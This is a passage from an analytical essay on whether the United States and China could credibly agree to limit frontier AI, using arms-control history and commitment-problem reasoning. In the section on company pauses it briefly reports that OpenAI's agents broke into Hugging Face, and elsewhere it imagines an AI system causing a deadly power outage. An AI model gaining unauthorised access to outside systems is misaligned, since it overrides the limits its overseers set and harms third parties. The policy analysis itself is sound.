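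That treaty began as an American offer in 1981, when Reagan proposed that both countries give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Many people thought the proposal was designed to be refused, because the Soviet Union had already deployed its missiles and the United States had not. Gorbachev eventually accepted it, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. He also accepted intrusive inspections. The United States then dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right at sensitive American sites. Gorbachev's acceptance had in effect tested both proposals, and showed that the United States was ready to carry out the first but not the second.

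Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification* that accepting inspection is an act of trust, because a government makes itself vulnerable by letting a rival look. To accept inspection, Gorbachev had to believe that the United States would not use what it learned to attack the Soviet Union. This complicates the claim that checking conduct can replace trust.

In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with river-crossing units that an invading army would need. George H. W. Bush's new administration still spent its first months reviewing policy, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, warned that the Soviet Union might only be trying to divide the West.

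In "Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation" (2000), Kydd interprets Gorbachev's policy as a series of costly signals, because a Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have been less willing to give up the means to do so. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth disagree in "Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War" (2000). They argue that the Soviet economy could no longer sustain the Cold War, which would have pushed most leaders in Gorbachev's place to retreat. On that view, the cuts were mainly evidence of economic strain and a weaker guide to Soviet aims.

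Economic weakness is a good explanation for the timing of Gorbachev's cuts but a weaker one for which forces he cut. A hostile government that only needed a rest would have looked for the largest savings and kept its best means of attack. Gorbachev gave up missiles that were already built and cost little to keep, and river-crossing units that were a tiny part of the budget. Economic weakness also does not make an offer insincere, since a government that cannot afford an arms race has a good reason to keep an agreement, at least until it recovers.

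Gorbachev's government admitted inspectors to Soviet missile sites, as the INF Treaty required, while Biopreparat continued its work on biological weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. A rival that judged Soviet sincerity as a whole would therefore have been wrong about one of the two treaties.

### Which evidence helped

| Case | Sacrifice that was hard to reverse | Inspectors | Precision of terms | Response to a counter-offer | Intelligence |
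|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | Scrapped ships | None | Named ships and tonnages | Washington accepted limits on its Pacific bases | Washington read Japanese cables |
| Stalin Note, 1952 | None before a treaty | Moscow refused a UN commission | Clear on neutrality, vague on elections | Moscow rejected terms that a sincere government might also have rejected | Moscow knew much about Western positions |
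| Biological weapons, 1972 | American stocks, but Moscow could not confirm it | None | Depended on the purpose of the work | None made | Mostly suspicions until 1989 |
| Gorbachev, 1985–88 | Destroyed missiles | Admitted | Numbers and sites | Moscow accepted Reagan's 1981 idea | Satellites could watch withdrawals |

Both successful cases involved an irreversible sacrifice that the rival could confirm. The destruction of the American germ weapon stocks shows that a sacrifice is not enough if the rival cannot confirm it. Negotiators in 1921 could do without inspectors only because battleships were so hard to hide.

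Precise terms helped because they made evasion easier to recognise. If Japan had laid down a new battleship in 1925, it would clearly have broken the Washington Naval Treaty, but a government suspected of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention could say that its fermenter was for vaccines.

Counter-offers gave the quickest evidence, but they are easy to design badly. A good one must be acceptable to a sincere government and painful for a bluffing one, and the side making it must want it to be accepted. Scammon and Tufts met these conditions fairly well by adding a date to the Soviet draft's own promises. The formal Western reply did not meet them, because it asked the Soviets to give up what they said they wanted.

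Intelligence was most useful when a government had already made a decision and written it down. Intelligence from Moscow would have been less useful in 1952 if Stalin was waiting to see how the West responded before deciding. It also helped the side making the offer, and a bluff is harder to detect when the bluffer is well informed.

### Judging people across a table

Many leaders have believed that meeting their rival could take the place of such evidence. After visiting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Reagan formed a good impression of Gorbachev, and he was right. In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner thinks the missile treaty would have been impossible if the two men had not come to trust each other.

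Experiments suggest that personal impressions of sincerity are weak evidence. In "Accuracy of Deception Judgments" (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 participants, who believed 61 percent of the true statements and 53 percent of the lies. If a president thought there was a 30 percent chance that a rival was sincere, and then came away from a meeting convinced, those rates would justify raising the figure only to about 33 percent. People whose jobs involved detecting lies did little better than anyone else.

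Most of those participants were judging strangers, often from short recordings, whereas leaders may meet several times. The political scientist Marcus Holmes argues in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that people can pick up signs of each other's intentions in person that they would miss in letters. Reagan and Gorbachev met five times between 1985 and 1988. But Reagan could also compare what Gorbachev said with what the Soviet Union did between meetings, so it is hard to tell how much he learned from meeting him.

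Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) finds that leaders rely on personal impressions and on evidence that fits their existing beliefs, while their intelligence services concentrate on military strength. This could lead to serious disagreement over AI if, for example, a president returned from a summit convinced by his counterpart while his analysts pointed to new data centres.

Deborah Larson argues in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that governments with compatible aims often fail to cooperate because distrust leads each to misread the other's motives and dismiss sincere offers. She recommends a series of small agreements that let each side test the other at limited risk.

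Research on insincere negotiation is more useful for deciding when to be suspicious. Min argues in *Words of War* that belligerents are more likely to negotiate insincerely when outsiders press them to talk and the fighting has not yet shown who is winning. Both conditions have rough counterparts in AI, where the public is worried and each government still hopes to come out ahead. That would give Washington and Beijing reason to doubt each other's offers, and outsiders reason to doubt both.

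### Offers that nobody remembers

These four cases are famous because they ended in a treaty, a scandal or a long argument, so they may not be typical. Suppose rivals made 100 offers over a century, 30 sincere and 70 bluffs. If 15 of the sincere offers became treaties and investigators exposed 10 of the bluffs, a historian who knew only those 25 would think most offers were sincere, having missed the 15 sincere offers that rivals ignored and the 60 bluffs that came to nothing.

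A less famous case shows that a government can offer a visible troop cut without becoming more peaceful. In October 1979 Leonid Brezhnev announced that he would withdraw 20,000 troops and 1,000 tanks from East Germany, which looked like a smaller version of Gorbachev's announcement nine years later. NATO governments took it as an attempt to stop them from deploying new missiles, and in December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

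Writers on AI also choose historical examples that support their arguments. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the Cold War of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a new détente based on AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Both precedents are real, but neither shows how often such agreements succeed.

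### Battleships, germs and training runs

The counter-offer test transfers to AI fairly easily. Donald Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails", so Beijing could reply by proposing a limit, a date and one data centre in each country where neutral monitors would start work. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control, so Washington could ask him to agree on what that means for a particular weapon and how each side would demonstrate it. Neither should add a condition about chip exports that a sincere rival might refuse for other reasons. Both would have to be ready to admit monitors themselves, which the Americans were not when they asked for inspections anywhere in 1987.

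A very large training run needs expensive equipment that outsiders can count, somewhat as they could count battleships. Small improvements to an existing model are more like research on germs, which a few people can do in an ordinary building for reasons that may be harmless. The drafters of 1921 faced a similar difference and limited ships but not aircraft. That made their treaty workable, but aircraft carriers later decided much of the war in the Pacific. An AI agreement that covered only the largest training runs could likewise miss the more important danger, even if every party kept it honestly.

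Irreversible sacrifices are also harder to make in AI, because a laboratory can keep a copy of any model it deletes. Destroying chips would be more like scrapping ships, but no government has proposed it.

The time needed to judge sincerity is a bigger problem. More than three years passed between Gorbachev's test moratorium and his speech at the United Nations, and some American officials were still unconvinced after the speech. If the computation used for frontier training doubles every six months, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The Washington conference is more encouraging because it took only twelve weeks, but Hughes arrived with a finished plan and could read the other side's diplomatic messages.

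The Japanese and Soviet governments also had a strong reason to want limits, because the arms they were giving up were a burden on their economies. Frontier AI is expensive too, but companies and governments expect it to make them richer. A rival therefore cannot treat the other side's strained budget as evidence of sincerity, as the Americans could in 1921, and would need more evidence from its conduct.

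## Whether a sincere government can bind its companies and successors

Even if the United States and China each judged correctly that the other's leader wanted a cap on training runs and meant to keep it, the agreement could fail, because a leader may lack the power to deliver it and a successor may drop it. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996. There was little reason to doubt his sincerity, since the United States had stopped testing four years earlier. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China signed on the same day as Clinton and has not ratified it either.

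### Three forms of American promise

An American president could make a promise on AI in three main forms.

| Form | What the president needs | Whom it binds | How a successor can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | The United States under international law; companies often only after Congress passes a further law | Notice under the exit clause, which presidents have given without a vote in Congress |
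| Executive agreement | A signature, sometimes with a majority in both houses | The same, but companies only as far as existing or new law allows | Notice, as the agreement's terms require |
| Informal understanding | The other leader's assent | Nobody, legally | A change of policy at any time |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. Semafor reported in May 2026 that opinion on an AI channel with China did not divide cleanly by party. A president therefore could not count on his own party's support, though the other party would not oppose him as a bloc. Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) says that AI is poorly suited to treaties that limit things states can define and count. A limit written in FLOP would need frequent revision, and each change might need another Senate vote unless the treaty let a joint commission make it.

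A treaty shows that an agreement has support beyond one president, but it doesn't prevent the next president from withdrawing. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told Baker (2024) that George W. Bush and Donald Trump both acted lawfully when they used exit clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties, though she disagreed with both decisions.

Executive agreements are easier to conclude than treaties. Richard Nixon used one in 1972 to limit American and Soviet missiles for five years, and both houses of Congress approved it by majority vote. Under a 1961 law, a president needs either a treaty or an act of Congress to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether that law covers a cap on commercial training runs.

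The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was an informal understanding for the United States, and Trump left it three years later. But informal agreements don't always end quickly. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026) reports that Trump had apparently not rescinded the Lima statement on nuclear weapons by July. The statement probably lasted because it required neither government to do anything it disliked, which would not be true of a cap.

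The Geneva talks of 2024 ended when the Biden administration left office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes this mainly to how the talks were staffed. Generalist diplomats and White House officials ran them, and no agency with technical knowledge of frontier AI and authority over it had a reason to keep them going.

### What arms control negotiators reportedly expect

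Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the American government. Their 2026 post is titled "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Liron Shapira, who interviewed the brothers on his podcast Doom Debates, said they had drawn on interviews with "the top arms control negotiators" and expected no treaty if things continued as they were. He doesn't name the negotiators in his introduction or say how many there were, so it is hard to judge how widely other negotiators share this view.

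Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. But a few months earlier, in July, NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quoted him as saying that a treaty with China was starting to look like something that would "have to be on the table". He may have changed his mind, or he may think a treaty is necessary but unobtainable.

The Harris brothers instead expect leaders to make a deal after a disaster. In Jeremie Harris's example, an AI system cuts off power to 93 million people for a month, and two million die. Trump would then deal directly with Xi and would need to be sure that China had stopped. Harris says the United States can't confidently verify that today, so Gladstone wants Washington to prepare its enforcement tools before such a disaster.

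Others also think a crisis may have to come first. In Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that agreement on concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis". McGuire points out that American-Soviet nuclear talks had achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that the two countries signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of it.

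That precedent partly weakens the Harrises' reasoning, because the test ban was a treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, seven weeks after the signing. By contrast, the 1991 START treaty followed nine years of work, as If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes. A disaster large enough to produce a deal between leaders might also produce 67 votes in the Senate. Without those votes, the deal would be an executive agreement or an informal understanding, and a successor could abandon it once the fear had passed. A disaster could also divide the two governments if each blamed the other's laboratories.

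### Who can commit China

China's national legislature ratifies important treaties, but it does not defy the Party leadership, so Xi Jinping doesn't need to win over hostile legislators. His difficulty would be getting many separate agencies to carry out what he had promised.

Asia Society describes eight Chinese bodies that share authority over AI. The internet regulator clears chatbots and similar services for release, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and the state planning commission coordinates investment in computing. The foreign ministry represents China abroad. The science ministry, two security ministries and the armed forces also have roles. No single body both specialises in judging frontier models and has authority across all these areas.

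Responsibility for AI is also divided among China's top leaders. He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent, oversees finance and trade. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy, while Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, has influence over the internet regulator and the security services. The military follows AI through its own channel. Asia Society concludes that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. If He Lifeng promised to limit military training runs, Washington would need some sign that Xi had ordered the army to comply. Adding the AI safety scientist Zeng Yi to Beijing's delegation would be a smaller sign.

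The Party can stop a company. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Lee and Hedlin report that the internet regulator and the planning commission have sent officials to Chinese AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But restricting releases would not stop a laboratory from training a model and using it only internally.

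Beijing also can't stop company activity it doesn't know about, and Chinese companies have reportedly resisted its early efforts to inventory their data, according to Asia Society. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues more broadly that research on China's political economy gives clear reasons to expect treaty mechanisms to fail there.

Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, China agreed to end production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, by 2010. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of a recent rise in global emissions of the gas. Factories there had apparently kept making or using it because it was cheap. After foreign scientists drew attention to the problem, the Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell.

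Dodge and Hochberg assume that if Chinese companies broke an AI treaty, the Party would have wanted them to. The CFC-11 case shows that a violation by companies doesn't imply that the Party wanted it. The case also suggests that a rival can learn more from how Beijing responds once a violation comes to light than from the violation itself. Beijing would have less excuse for failing to notice a frontier training run, which needs thousands of chips, than a small foam factory.

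### Company promises as evidence of national restraint

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The company may have made the original promise sincerely and then found it too hard to keep while others raced ahead. The case shows foreign governments that a company can withdraw its own pledge whenever it likes.

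Actual pauses are better evidence than pledges. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

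These pauses suggest that American engineers take the danger seriously. They are much weaker evidence of national policy, because the companies chose when to stop and could choose when to restart. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Beijing could interpret American companies' calls to slow down as a warning about its own laboratories, or as an opportunity to sell Chinese models around the world while the Americans hesitated. Chinese state media called Dario Amodei's proposal a ploy to delay China's AI development, according to Hindustan Times. Amodei had made that accusation easier to make by also calling for tighter limits on China's access to chips.

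In September, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. These evaluators could make a pause easier to believe by confirming that a training run had stopped. This would help Beijing only if they could publish what they found and the company could not dismiss them for it. Lee and Hedlin want an industry body or a government agency to choose and pay AI companies' auditors, and applying the same rule to embedded evaluators would make them more credible abroad.

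The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks more like a national commitment, because Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of six technology companies. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Lee and Hedlin add that it seems to leave most safety testing to the laboratories, and that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator. Trump has also called the wider alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. A Chinese official could take the Accord as evidence that Washington accepts some oversight in principle, but could hardly take it as a promise to slow down.

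The American government can restrict an AI company. In 2026 it used export regulations to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Asia Society. That order is stronger evidence of state control than the Accord, but it did not limit what the company could build. Beijing would learn more from an order that stopped an American training run on safety grounds.

Washington should judge Chinese companies in the same way. The developer Z.ai and the research group Concordia AI are working on a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and delays the release of red models until they have been reviewed. Delaying a valuable model under this framework would show that Z.ai was serious. It would be evidence about Beijing only if regulators required other laboratories to do the same.

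### How a shifting lead undoes a sincere promise

Even a government that fully controls its companies may stop wanting the agreement, which is the basic commitment problem. Suppose Beijing gains 10 if an agreement holds for its full term and loses 30 if Washington leaves early because a breakthrough has put American laboratories far ahead. Beijing should then sign only if it thinks the chance of such an exit is below 25 percent.

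Suppose Washington is sincere today, but each year there is a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough that would make leaving an agreement worthwhile. The chance rises to 19 percent over two years and 27 percent over three. Beijing could therefore accept a two-year agreement and refuse a three-year one without doubting Washington's present intentions. Washington could make the same calculation about a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking.

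The shift can also come from a third country. New START limited only American and Russian nuclear forces, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the two main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's nuclear buildup had made the American arsenal too small. A cap covering only American and Chinese laboratories could fail in the same way if developers elsewhere began to catch up.

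### Ways to make a promise last

One remedy is to pass domestic laws before the talks. Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make its tests of frontier models mandatory, and a law could also require the incident reporting that Paul Triolo recommended in comments to VOA. Such a law would bind companies whoever was president, and a successor would need Congress to repeal it. The usual objection is that a country that restrains itself first has less to offer in negotiations. This is a serious problem for a cap on training runs but a minor one for testing and reporting, which protect a country even if its rival does nothing. China could pass a new law more easily, but foreigners would be less sure that the Party would apply it against its own wishes.

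Neither government would have to go first if both made their limits conditional, which would address Wagman's concern about restraint by one side alone. Congress could pass a cap that took effect once neutral inspectors confirmed that China had registered its chips and adopted the same cap, and China could set the same conditions for the United States. But conditions can delay an agreement indefinitely. The test-ban treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. A condition involving only two countries would be easier to meet, as long as it specified acts that inspectors could confirm and a date for them.

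Short renewable terms suit a technology that changes quickly. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to in 2021, two days before the treaty expired. Biden didn't need another Senate vote, because the treaty already provided for the extension. But at each renewal the less satisfied party can demand something new, and laboratories on both sides would prepare to race as the date approached. With a short term, the weaker side would know when to prepare for the other to leave, but the term wouldn't prevent a breakthrough.

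An exit clause with a notice period gives similar protection within a longer term. If six months' notice let Beijing restart its own projects and halved its loss to 15, Beijing could tolerate a 40 percent chance that Washington would leave. With the same yearly risk of a breakthrough, it would then accept a four-year agreement but not a five-year one.

Notice helps only if the departing government keeps to the limits until the period ends. Otherwise it could prepare in secret and announce its exit when it was ready. Domestic rules on notice may not bind a president either. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice the following May without waiting. An AI agreement could require inspectors to remain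 in the data centres until the last day of the notice period, so that the other side would know at once if a training run started early.
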